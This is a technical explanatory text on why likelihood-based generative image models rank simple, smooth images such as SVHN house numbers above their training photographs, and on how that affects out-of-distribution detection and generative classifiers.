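Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that it has roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets they compared, and the formula correctly predicts that SVHN and both CIFAR datasets score higher than ImageNet under a model trained on ImageNet.

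They also tested the prediction by changing the images. Moving every colour value towards 128, the middle of the scale, makes an image greyer and reduces the variance. Moving each value halfway cuts the variance to a quarter. As the images became greyer, the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose. A completely grey image, the extreme case, scored 0.589 bits per dimension, far better than any dataset, although it looks nothing like the training photographs.

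### Limits of the variance argument

Nalisnick and colleagues call their expansion a crude approximation, and several of its assumptions hold only loosely. For example, it treats the mean images of SVHN and CIFAR-10 as equal, but they differ by up to 38 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The quadratic is also reliable only near x₀, the mean image, and real images are not near it. The CIFAR-10 variances add up to 189.2, so a typical photograph is at an ℓ2 distance of about 13.8 from the mean image, more than 27 times the bound of 0.5 often used for adversarial perturbations.

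The fourth step also simplifies the flow by treating each shift as a fixed amount, although a network calculates the shift from the other half of the image. Without that dependence, the flow would be little more than a Gaussian model that treats pixel positions as independent. So although the sign holds for all weights in the formula, this is less certain for a real constant-volume Glow, for which the experiment is better evidence.

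The argument does not cover flows that can change volume from image to image, and for these the sign of the likelihood gap is not fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN at the same time. The two datasets separated clearly, so the network could tell them apart but did not learn to from maximum likelihood alone. But when they trained RealNVP to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA instead, SVHN still scored about as high as CIFAR-10.

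The assumption in the fifth step, that colour values vary independently, is probably the most damaging. Neighbouring pixels in real images are usually similar, and a good model penalises neighbours that differ. Suppose that a model's log-density for two neighbouring pixels, measured from their means, is

−100 (x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)²

In one invented dataset, the two pixels are always equal and each has variance 1, so the average log-density is −4. In another, the pixels are independent and each has variance 0.8, so the average log-density is −161.6. A formula that ignored the correlation between the pixels would wrongly give the second dataset the higher average, by 40.4, because its variance is smaller.

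Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that differences between neighbouring pixels are related to likelihood in real images too. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the density a model gave them, and separately by how little neighbouring pixels differed in brightness. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.55 for PixelCNN++ and 0.73 for iGPT, both autoregressive models. Smooth images often have low overall variance as well, so we can't tell from these correlations whether smoothness or low variance matters more.

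The graying experiment also doesn't show whether the model responds to overall variance or to differences between neighbouring pixels, because graying reduces both and would raise the likelihood in either case. Later explanations involve how simple an image is, the design of the networks, or the difference between high density and high probability in many dimensions.

### What happens to a likelihood detector

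Researchers often evaluate detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Here it is the chance that a random test image from the dataset the model was trained on has a higher likelihood than a random image from the other dataset. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. The table gives the AUROCs that Kirichenko and colleagues measured for Glow and that Bomatter and colleagues measured for their flow-matching models.

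| Training dataset | Other dataset | Glow | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 52.9% | 49.6% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.4% | 17.9% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 69.1% | 72.8% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 99.9% |

An AUROC of 5.5% tightly limits what any threshold can do. The AUROC is the share of house numbers that the detector rejects, averaged over all false-alarm rates, and that share never falls as the false-alarm rate rises. A detector that rejects 5% of CIFAR-10 test images can therefore reject at most about 6% of house numbers, or the average would be higher than 5.5%. The other house numbers pass through to the classifier, which has to label each one as a frog, a truck or another of its ten classes.

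Reversing the rule, so that the detector rejects images with unusually high likelihoods, would catch most house numbers but let static through. It would also fail for a model trained on SVHN. A designer who doesn't know in advance where the strange images will come from can't tell which rule to use. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed rejecting both extremes, but found that this could not work when the likelihoods overlap, as they did almost completely for a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. They also report that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it assigns house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs.

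Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang discovered the reversal independently, at about the same time as Nalisnick's group. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reports an AUROC of 7.5% for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The same model separated photographs from random noise perfectly, but its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down was 50.6%, about the same as guessing.

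Choi and her co-authors also proposed a fix. They trained five Glow models from different starting weights and scored each image by its average log-likelihood minus the variance of the five log-likelihoods. They expected the log-likelihoods to vary less for familiar images than for strange ones. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 7.5% to 100%. This surprised them, because in their experiments with simple Gaussian models the score had the same weakness as the plain likelihood.

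Other groups have not been able to reproduce that result. The 2019 typicality paper describes an attempt with five Glow models in which every SVHN score overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or exceeded them. Changing the optimiser and stopping training early, the two differences from Choi's set-up that the paper identifies, did not change the result. Bomatter and colleagues trained five flow-matching models and reached an AUROC of only 33.2%. Scores varied across the five models about as much for ordinary photographs as for house numbers, so subtracting the variance did little to separate the two sets of images.

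## What image likelihood ranks: smooth images above detailed ones

A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher likelihoods to images of house numbers, which are mostly plain digits on plain backgrounds, than to the photographs it was trained on. Within CIFAR-10, too, photographs with smooth backgrounds and large even areas get higher likelihoods than crowded, finely textured ones. Because likelihood values are hard to compare between models, Lu and colleagues measured this pattern using only the order in which each model ranks the images by likelihood.

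### Ranking the images of one dataset

They compared the models' orderings of the CIFAR-10 test images by Spearman rank correlation. For n images, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an image's positions in the two orderings. Identical orderings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and opposite ones −1. If one model ranks five images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

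They also ranked the images by JPEG file size, smallest first. JPEG uses few bytes for smooth areas and many for fine detail, so this ordering runs from simple to complex images. The table covers two autoregressive models, PixelCNN++ and iGPT, and a diffusion model, all of which supply a likelihood.

| Model | JPEG ordering | Diffusion | PixelCNN++ | iGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.89 | – | 0.75 |
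| Diffusion | 0.76 | – | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – |

Lu's group used a diffusion model trained on 64×64 ImageNet images and enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to fit it. The model's close agreement with PixelCNN++ therefore can't come from shared training images.

Correlations across different photographs can't show whether likelihood depends on smoothness itself or on something that goes with it, such as the kind of object shown. Bomatter and colleagues separated the two by altering the same photographs in 19 ways. Using likelihoods from their flow-matching model to tell clean images from altered ones gave an AUROC of 100% for several kinds of random noise, but only 20% for Gaussian blur and 19% for reduced contrast. The blurred or low-contrast image was therefore more likely than the clean one in about four out of five pairs.

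### Retraining on the least likely images

If models rank smooth images highly because such images are common in the training data, removing them should change the ranking. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained new models on only the least likely 10% of the training images, which are also the most complex. They then trained each model on only the least likely photograph, which was the same one for iGPT, Glow and PixelCNN++.

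The table gives the rank correlation between each retrained model and the original on the test images. Where there are two values, they come from widely separated points in training.

| Training data | iGPT | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely 10% | 0.80, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| Least likely image only | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

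After training on one crowded photograph, iGPT and Glow still ranked thousands of unseen images by likelihood from simple to complex. The frequency of smooth images in the training set can't explain this. But even a crowded photograph contains many neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which is probably enough for a network to learn that neighbours tend to match.

PixelCNN++ is the exception. After training on the single image, it ranked test images more by how closely they resembled that image in colour and texture. Lu's group suspects that the model's convolutional design easily overfits such local features.

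The last row shows that iGPT and PixelCNN++ acquire the preference through training, since their untrained versions rank images almost at random. Glow's architecture produces part of the ranking before training.

### Networks that supply no likelihood

Lu and colleagues also studied I-JEPA and DINOv2, networks that turn an image into a list of features and were not designed to output probabilities. To get a density, they treated the features as Gaussian and added a term for how much the network stretches space around the image, as in a flow. The resulting score need not integrate to one, so it is not a likelihood, and findings about it may reflect how they constructed it as much as the network.

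I-JEPA's score correlated at 0.58 with the JPEG ordering and at 0.46 to 0.49 with the diffusion model and iGPT. DINOv2's score was nearly uncorrelated with the likelihoods from the diffusion model (−0.05), PixelCNN++ (−0.07) and iGPT (−0.02). Lu's group attributes this to the heavy enlargement that CIFAR-10 images needed to fit DINOv2. On ImageNet photographs, DINOv2's score correlated with those of I-JEPA and the diffusion model at 0.54 to 0.57, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

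A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a short random code into an image but doesn't provide the image's likelihood. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, calculated the density of each generated image from its code and from how much the network stretches space around that code. They then trained a second network to predict this density for any image. With a GAN trained on MNIST, the most likely digits were all 1s, which are mostly black background. When they removed every 1 from the training set, 1s still ranked highest.

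### Explanation by input complexity

In 2020, Serrà and colleagues observed that likelihood closely follows an image's compressed file size and proposed that strange images score high when they are simpler than the training images. The correlations above support the observation about file size.

They also follow to some extent from the link between likelihood and compression. JPEG and an ideal compressor built on the model both exploit smoothness, so both will need few bits for largely the same images. Input complexity is therefore more a description of the ranking than its cause, and it doesn't explain why a model trained on one crowded photograph would compress smooth images well.

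The rule also has exceptions. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, built a test from synthetic images whose outliers were slightly more complex than the training images. A correction for complexity failed completely on this test with an autoregressive model.

### Explanation by local pixel correlations

Kirichenko and colleagues found a mechanism in the coupling layers of flows such as RealNVP and Glow, which use one part of the image to calculate a shift t and a scale s for each value x in the rest:

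y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The layer adds the sum of s over the transformed values to the log-likelihood, so training pushes s up. But a large s also makes y large, unless −t predicts x well enough that x + t is close to zero before the scaling. A large y moves the latent vector away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the latent term.

If the typical prediction error is 0.1, the layer can multiply by 10 and gain ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for that value. Halving the error adds one bit per value, so a layer that transforms half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values gains 1,536 bits when all its errors halve.

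The easiest way to predict a hidden pixel is to copy its neighbours, and this works on almost any picture. Kirichenko et al. trained a small RealNVP on images of clothing and found that its layers predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. The layers' scale factors were largest in even backgrounds. Edges of the original picture were still visible in the latent vectors, so the flow had encoded the picture's appearance more than its content.

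They then hid the top or bottom half of the image instead of scattered pixels, to test prediction without nearby visible pixels. The first layer predicted its hidden half poorly, but the second and third predicted theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. This mechanism isn't specific to the training images.

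Results from Lu and colleagues fit this mechanism. In Glow, the ranking of images by likelihood had a correlation of 0.9975 with the ranking by the volume term, which contains all the scales, and only 0.588 with the ranking by the latent term. The constant-volume Glow that also gave house numbers higher likelihoods has no scales, but accurate shifts still raise its likelihood through the latent term, because they leave small values near the centre of the Gaussian.

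Noise ruins these predictions, as expected. When Lu's group added faint Gaussian noise to SVHN, its likelihoods under Glow fell below those of CIFAR-10. They give the noise variance as 0.0064, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. But the variance of the SVHN pixels rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which instead fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or less than 2 steps out of 255. CIFAR-10's variance was still much higher, at 0.06262, so by the earlier variance argument SVHN should have kept its higher likelihoods.

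Lu's group concludes that a quadratic approximation is too coarse to explain the effect. The approximation assumes that pixels vary independently, which is enough to account for its failure. Faint noise hardly changes a pixel's total variance, but it makes neighbouring pixels differ by much more than the model predicts.

Kirichenko's account was written for flows, but autoregressive models also predict each value from nearby earlier ones. The effect doesn't require a deep network. Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian, which captures only the correlations between pairs of values, to CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN was 2%, worse than the 16% of their PixelCNN++. Of the explanations here, local correlation has the most direct experimental support.

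### Explanation by typical sets

Nalisnick and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a model might assign high density to images unlike its training data and still model its training distribution correctly. A distribution's typical set consists of the points whose negative log-density is close to its average, the entropy. Nearly all samples fall in this set, but in high dimensions it may not include the points of highest density.

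For example, a Gaussian over CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. If its mean is a uniform grey image and its standard deviation is 1 in every dimension, the log-density at distance r from the grey image is −r²/2 − 2,823 nats.

- The grey image itself has r = 0 and a log-density of −2,823, the highest possible.
- A random sample has a squared distance of 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 78. Nearly all samples are therefore between 53 and 58 from the grey image, with a log-density around −4,359.

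The grey image is denser than a typical sample by a factor of e^1,536. Yet the chance of drawing a sample within a distance of 50 of it is less than one in a trillion, because the region near the centre has so little volume. Halving the distance from 55.4 to 27.7 raises the density by a factor of e^1,152 but shrinks the enclosed volume by a factor of 2^3,072, or about e^2,129.

This idea explains why a Glow trained on photographs never generates house numbers despite their high likelihoods. Wang and colleagues also showed that a correct model can rank strange images above ordinary ones. They treated a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and made outliers by setting half of its code to zero, which moves them towards the centre. The outliers had a higher density under the autoencoder, and a PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 of the autoencoder's samples also gave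 them higher likelihoods, as a correct model should.

Typicality implies that high-density points may be rare, but it doesn't explain which images they are or why models with such different designs should agree on the smooth ones. It also depends on the strange images having unusual likelihoods, and an image can have a typical likelihood by accident. In the Gaussian above, a flat image with every value exactly one standard deviation above the mean is at a distance of √3,072 from the mean, in the middle of the typical range, yet the Gaussian would practically never produce it.

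### Explanation by entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity for the average log-likelihood that a model p gives to images from a distribution q:

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q ‖ p) − H(q)

The first term measures how badly the model fits these images. The second, the entropy H(q), depends only on how varied the images are. A dataset with low entropy can therefore have a high average log-likelihood even when the model fits it badly.

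On SVHN house numbers, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 uses on average about 1,020 more bits per image than a Glow trained on SVHN. No model can use fewer bits on average than the entropy, so the CIFAR-10 model's misfit on house numbers is at least that large. The entropy of the house numbers is low enough to outweigh this misfit, so the model still gives them higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

Even if a pattern holds on average, most individual images may not follow it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show when most do. If the average difference in log-likelihood between a strange image and a training image is five times its standard deviation, the strange image scores higher in at least 96% of random pairs.

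They acknowledge a weakness in their account. If photographs and house numbers don't overlap at all, a perfect model of photographs gives house numbers zero density, so the misfit is infinite and the average log-likelihood of house numbers is negative infinity. Real models give house numbers a high likelihood, so part of the problem must be that the models are wrong. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that this is the main cause. Entropy by itself also can't explain why one CIFAR-10 photograph ranks above another, because it is a property of a whole dataset.

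### What the repairs remove from the score

Most repairs keep the trained model and change the score that a detector computes from it.

**Likelihood ratios** remove what the image shares with images in general. The detector subtracts the image's log-likelihood under a second, reference model r. On average, the entropy cancels:

E_q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p)

The score is then low when the images fit the reference model better than the trained one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report that Ren and colleagues trained the reference model on randomly altered training images, while Schirrmeister and colleagues trained theirs on 80 million small images. The choice of reference model strongly affects the results. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports that a ratio raised the AUROC from 2.6% to 85.1% for a flow trained on CIFAR-10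 and tested on SVHN, but lowered it from 58.2% to 18.3% for a flow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10.

**The complexity correction** of Serrà and colleagues takes an image's bits per dimension under the trained model and subtracts the bits per dimension of its compressed file. This is also a likelihood ratio, with an ordinary compressor such as PNG as the reference model. A higher score marks an image as more of an outlier. Suppose a photograph needs 3.5 bits under the model and 5.5 as a PNG, while a house number needs 2.4 and 3.6. Their scores are −2.0 and −1.2, so the house number now looks stranger than the photograph. Lu's group reports that a JPEG-based correction to Glow left a correlation of 0.96 with the JPEG ordering, higher than for any uncorrected likelihood in their comparison. That result is so odd for a correction meant to remove the effect of simplicity that it is little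 evidence about Serrà's method.

**Typicality tests** do not treat a high likelihood as evidence that an image resembles the training data. The test by Nalisnick and colleagues flags a batch of images if its average log-likelihood is too far from the training average in either direction. They set the threshold by measuring this distance for many batches of held-out images. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. On CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. Kirichenko and colleagues also point out that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are either all familiar or all strange.

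**White-noise tests** check for leftover structure instead of using the likelihood. Wang and colleagues subtract an autoregressive model's prediction from each value and check whether the errors are correlated at fixed distances down the image. For images like the training data, the errors should resemble uncorrelated noise. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN rose from 16% to 83%. The simple Gaussian model reached 95%, which suggests that the standard tests mostly measure differences in texture. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 classes with different subjects, the white-noise test reached only 58% with the autoregressive model and 60% with the Gaussian.

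The flow-matching method of Bomatter and colleagues applies a related idea to the latent vector:

1. Run the flow backwards to turn the image into a vector of 3,072 numbers, which should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian.
2. Measure how far the spread of these numbers departs from the Gaussian bell curve.
3. Measure how uneven the vector's frequency spectrum is, since correlated values produce strong peaks.
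4. Compare both measurements with those of held-out familiar images, and use the more extreme of the two as the score.

They compared it with the likelihood and two of the repairs above on the same models, using single images. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training dataset | Other dataset | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality | Latent noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 78.2% | 79.0% | 94.6% |
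| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 61.5% | 42.1% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 7.7% | 65.6% | 98.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 22.4% | 68.8% | 91.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 72.9% | 95.4% | 98.6% |

The complexity correction improves results on the best-known pair but worsens them on three others. The typicality test flags CIFAR-10's plainest photographs as the most unusual, because the dataset contains images with both very high and very low likelihoods. The latent noise test does best in every row, but it still flags some familiar photographs with large even backgrounds because the flow fails to turn these areas into Gaussian noise.

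**Densities of features** replace the pixels with another representation of the image. A density depends on the representation, and even a different brightness scale can change which images rank as more likely. If a file stored the square of each brightness value x, the density would be multiplied by 1/(2x), which is 5 at a brightness of 0.1 and 0.56 at 0.9. Dark images would gain likelihood although their content was the same. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because the factor cancels. Another option is to choose a representation in which distances between images are meaningful.

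Krusinga and colleagues scored each image by the density of its GAN code alone, and CIFAR-10 photographs then scored above handwritten digits, as one would want. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on the internal features of ResNet-18, a discriminative classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the model's exact likelihood averaged an AUROC of 87.3% on similar datasets and 91.7% on very different ones, close to the 90.6% and 93.0% of a nearest-neighbour detector. With 200 ImageNet classes it fell to 52.2% and 63.8%, worse than a simple Gaussian on the same features. Kirichenko and colleagues also improved detection by training flows on features, and by narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers so that they couldn't predict every picture equally well.

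**Added noise** removes the advantage of simple images by making them less simple. Kim and Yoon compare an image's features, taken from a pretrained ResNet-152 network, with those of the training images. The less similar the image is, the more noise they add before computing its likelihood. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 2.6% to 99.2%. But it was 99.4% when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image, and 99.5% when they used the similarity alone, without the flow. On this pair, the likelihood adds nothing to the pretrained network's similarity score. The likelihood did help when they replaced the similarities with artificial, less reliable ones, raising the AUROC from about 76% to 82%. In that test the flow was trained on SVHN and the images to detect were CIFAR-10 photographs, a pair on which its plain likelihood already reached 99.7%.

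Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a speech model also gave high likelihoods to strange inputs. To detect mispronounced sounds, they replaced the likelihood with measurements of how the model's flow moves the relevant part of the signal.

These repairs were tested on other datasets, random noise and fixed alterations such as blur. None of the results above involves an attacker who adjusted images to pass the repaired test. The two repairs that rely on ResNet features have a weak point against such an attacker, because small adversarial perturbations can fool discriminative networks like ResNet.

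## How little the class label changes an image's likelihood

The smoothness rankings in the previous section concern the overall level of an image's likelihood, which cancels when a generative classifier compares classes. A model could therefore rank photographs by smoothness and still label them well, as long as it gave each one a slightly higher likelihood under the right class than under the others. Fetaya and colleagues looked at how strongly maximum likelihood training pushes a model to do this. Knowing the label of a CIFAR-10 photograph saves at most about 3 of the more than 10,000 bits needed to encode it.

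### The image term and the label term

The joint density of an image x and its label y is p(x) p(y|x). Taking negative logarithms splits the training loss into two terms:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The first is the image term and the second is the label term. Class-conditional models usually minimise −log p(x|y) instead, but this differs from the joint loss only by log p(y), which doesn't depend on the model if the class frequencies are known.

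Suppose a model ignores the label and gives each image the same likelihood under all C classes. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) = 1/C, so the label term is log C. The label term is zero for a classifier that always assigns probability 1 to the correct class. Ignoring the label therefore increases the label term by at most log C compared with using the label perfectly.

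For ten classes, log C is 3.32 bits. A CIFAR-10 image at 3.5 bits per dimension takes 3.5 × 3,072, or about 10,750 bits, so the label accounts for at most 0.03% of the loss. The gap in log-likelihood between house numbers and photographs is about 3,300 bits, or about a thousand times log C.

Compression gives the same result. If a compressor knows in advance that a picture shows a truck, it saves at most the 3.32 bits needed to pick "truck" from ten classes.

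Van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) had already found, in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, that adding the class label made little difference to their model's likelihood but greatly improved the look of the images it generated. Choosing among 1,000 ImageNet classes takes only about 10 bits, or 0.003 bits per dimension for a 32-by-32 image. Theis and colleagues similarly pointed out that changing a good model so that it produces noise 99% of the time lowers its log-likelihood for any image by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats.

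Ignoring the label adds at most 2.3 nats per image to a model's loss, but there is no limit to how much a confident mistake can add. Suppose a model is almost certain about every training image and right about 99.5% of them, but gives the true class a probability of e^−500 for the rest. Its average label term is then 2.5 nats, which is worse than if it had ignored the label. A gap of 500 nats is plausible when the log-likelihoods are around −7,450 nats. A model that can't classify reliably therefore has a lower loss if it gives all the classes similar likelihoods.

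Fetaya's group tried to limit the effect of confident mistakes. They replaced the Gaussian for each class with a Laplace or Cauchy distribution, which penalises distant points less, but saw no significant difference. They also report a negative result for a form of label smoothing, which caps the penalty by treating each label as slightly uncertain.

### Likelihoods with and without labels

In practice, labels often fail to improve the likelihood. Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) reported in *PixelCNN++* 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 without labels and 2.94 with them. Adding labels made the likelihood worse by about 61 bits per image, which they attributed to overfitting.

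*Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) compares several flows trained with and without labels. On CIFAR-10, a ten-layer masked autoregressive flow had an average log-likelihood of 3,049 nats without labels and 3,058 with them, a difference within the error bars. A ten-layer RealNVP fell from 2,568 to 2,475 with labels. The label carries at most 2.3 nats of information, too little to explain either change. The changes more likely reflect how well each training run went.

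Premkumar (2025), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, found a similar imbalance in pixel-space diffusion models. An ideal class-conditional model stores the information that a model without labels would store, plus the mutual information between images and labels, which can't exceed log C. The first part is far larger, and much of it goes into fine texture, where neighbouring pixels have to agree closely. Different classes largely share these textures, so they help little in telling the classes apart.

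### Accuracy and likelihood in flows

Fetaya and colleagues turned Glow into a generative classifier by giving each class its own Gaussian in latent space. The log-likelihood of an image under class y is then

log p(x|y) = log N(f(x); μ_y, Σ_y) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where μ_y is the centre of that class's Gaussian and Σ_y its covariance matrix. The volume term doesn't depend on the class, so the classifier only compares how well the latent vector f(x) fits each Gaussian. With maximum likelihood training, this model classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

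Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, attribute the poor accuracy to the loss, which contains only the centre of the image's own class. Training pulls f(x) towards that centre but doesn't push it away from the other nine, so the centres tend to drift together. Their flow reached 38.3% accuracy at 4.81 bits per dimension. The same network trained with only the image term reached 4.80, so the class labels made practically no difference to the fit. Fixing the centres some distance apart raised accuracy to 60.0% at 4.83 bits per dimension.

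### The reweighted loss

The usual remedy is to give the label term more weight. Fetaya and colleagues used

loss = −log p(x|y) / D − log p(y|x)

where D is the number of values in the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. At 3.5 bits per dimension, the first term is about 2.43 nats. Ignoring the label now adds 2.30 nats through the second term, so the model can no longer neglect it cheaply. The second term needs no separate classifier, because Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) from the ten class-conditional likelihoods. It also supplies the missing push, since p(y|x) falls when the latent vector moves closer to a wrong centre.

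*Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) had also scaled down the image term because an image has far more dimensions than a label. Its model fed a flow's latent vector to a linear classifier.

Fetaya's group also tried a "split prior", which reserves a small part of the latent vector for the class. The Gaussian for class 3, for example, is centred in this part on a vector with a 1 in the third position and 0 everywhere else. The rest of the latent vector follows a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the class and the reserved part. Training can then put extra weight on the few reserved numbers without forcing thousands of others to separate the classes.

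They tested reweighting on PixelCNN++ as well. The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Maximum likelihood | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Glow | Reweighted | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Glow | Split prior | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| PixelCNN++ | Maximum likelihood | 25.48% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | Reweighted | 85.78% | 3.34 |
| Flow of Ardizzone and colleagues | Maximum likelihood | 38.3% | 4.81 |
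| Flow of Ardizzone and colleagues | Reweighted | 89.7% | 5.25 |

The likelihoods are comparable only within each model. Fetaya's group added channels of random noise to the images for Glow, so the Glow figures differ slightly from published ones.

Every gain in accuracy came with a worse likelihood. Glow with the split prior lost 0.06 bits per dimension, or about 184 bits per image, although the label carries only 3.32 bits of information. PixelCNN++ lost about 890 bits per image. Judged by likelihood, the models that classified badly were therefore clearly better.

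The very low starting accuracy of PixelCNN++ should be treated with some caution, because Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had reached 72.4% with another class-conditional version of the model. In the version Fetaya's group trained, the label only selects one of ten components in the final prediction for each pixel. Salimans and colleagues fed the label into every convolutional layer, which probably makes it easier for the network to use. The label term had a weight of 1,000 in the reweighted PixelCNN++ and 1 in the reweighted Glow, so the two reweighted rows don't show which design handles the trade-off better.

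### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Others found the same pattern in different flows. *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (2019) attaches a classifier to the internal features of a flow and varies the weight of the image term. With full weight, a flow with coupling layers reached 67.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.54 bits per dimension. With a weight of 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions in the image, it reached 87.58% at 4.30. A flow with residual blocks, which are more flexible, went from 70.32% at 3.39 bits to 90.47% at 3.62, so its likelihood fell much less. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020), accuracy rises steadily with the weight on classification while the bits per dimension get worse.

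Probability theory doesn't require this trade-off, because the true distribution of images and labels would have both the best possible average likelihood and the best possible accuracy. The trade-off arises because a real network has limited capacity, and the loss barely changes if the network uses none of it for the label. The smaller penalty for residual blocks suggests that better models can reduce the trade-off. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) later reported a score-based model with 95.04% accuracy at 3.11 bits per dimension.

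A reweighted model can also be accurate without learning what a class looks like as a whole. When Ardizzone's group generated images from their model's Gaussian for frogs, they got only frog-like textures. They concluded that the model recognised frogs by texture alone, which conflicts with the idea that an attacker would have to change the whole image.

More recent models may still underuse the label. Chen and colleagues studied a visual autoregressive model, which predicts an image from a coarse version to a fine one. They fine-tuned it with a loss that raises an image's likelihood under the right label and lowers it under a wrong one. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 83.30% to 88.68%. But it rose almost as much, to 88.26%, when they instead combined the original model's likelihoods over ten slightly noisy copies of each image. Neglect of the label is therefore only one possible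 reason for the original model's lower accuracy. The fine-tuned model was slightly worse at recognising sketches, at 34.8% compared with 36.0%.

### Why a wrong label doesn't make an image an outlier

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had expected an image to have an abnormally low joint density with a wrong label. Fetaya and colleagues examined the simplest case by pairing ordinary test images with wrong labels.

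A small gap in log-likelihood is enough for a confident prediction. For the right class to have a probability of at least 1 − δ, its log-likelihood only needs to exceed every other class's by

log C + log((1 − δ) / δ)

For ten classes and δ = 0.00001, this is 2.3 + 11.5, or 13.8 nats. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* gives "about 6", which is the value in base-10 logarithms. The gap is tiny compared with the image's log-likelihood. Converted to bits and divided by the image's 3,072 dimensions, 13.8 nats is 0.0065 bits per dimension. A classifier that is 99.999% sure a photograph shows a cat could therefore assign it 3.5000 bits per dimension under "cat" and 3.5065 under "dog".

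The likelihoods of ordinary photographs differ by much more than the 20 bits between "cat" and "dog" in the example. Fetaya's group set their CIFAR-10 detector to reject images above 4.0 bits per dimension, and it rejected 21.4% of real test images. These images were at least 1,400 bits less likely than an average one. Such a detector would accept a smooth photograph of a cat labelled "dog" and reject a cluttered one labelled correctly.

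Fetaya and colleagues also compared likelihoods under the correct class with likelihoods under the most likely wrong class, over the whole test set. The gap between the two was much smaller than the variation from image to image, even though the model classified well.

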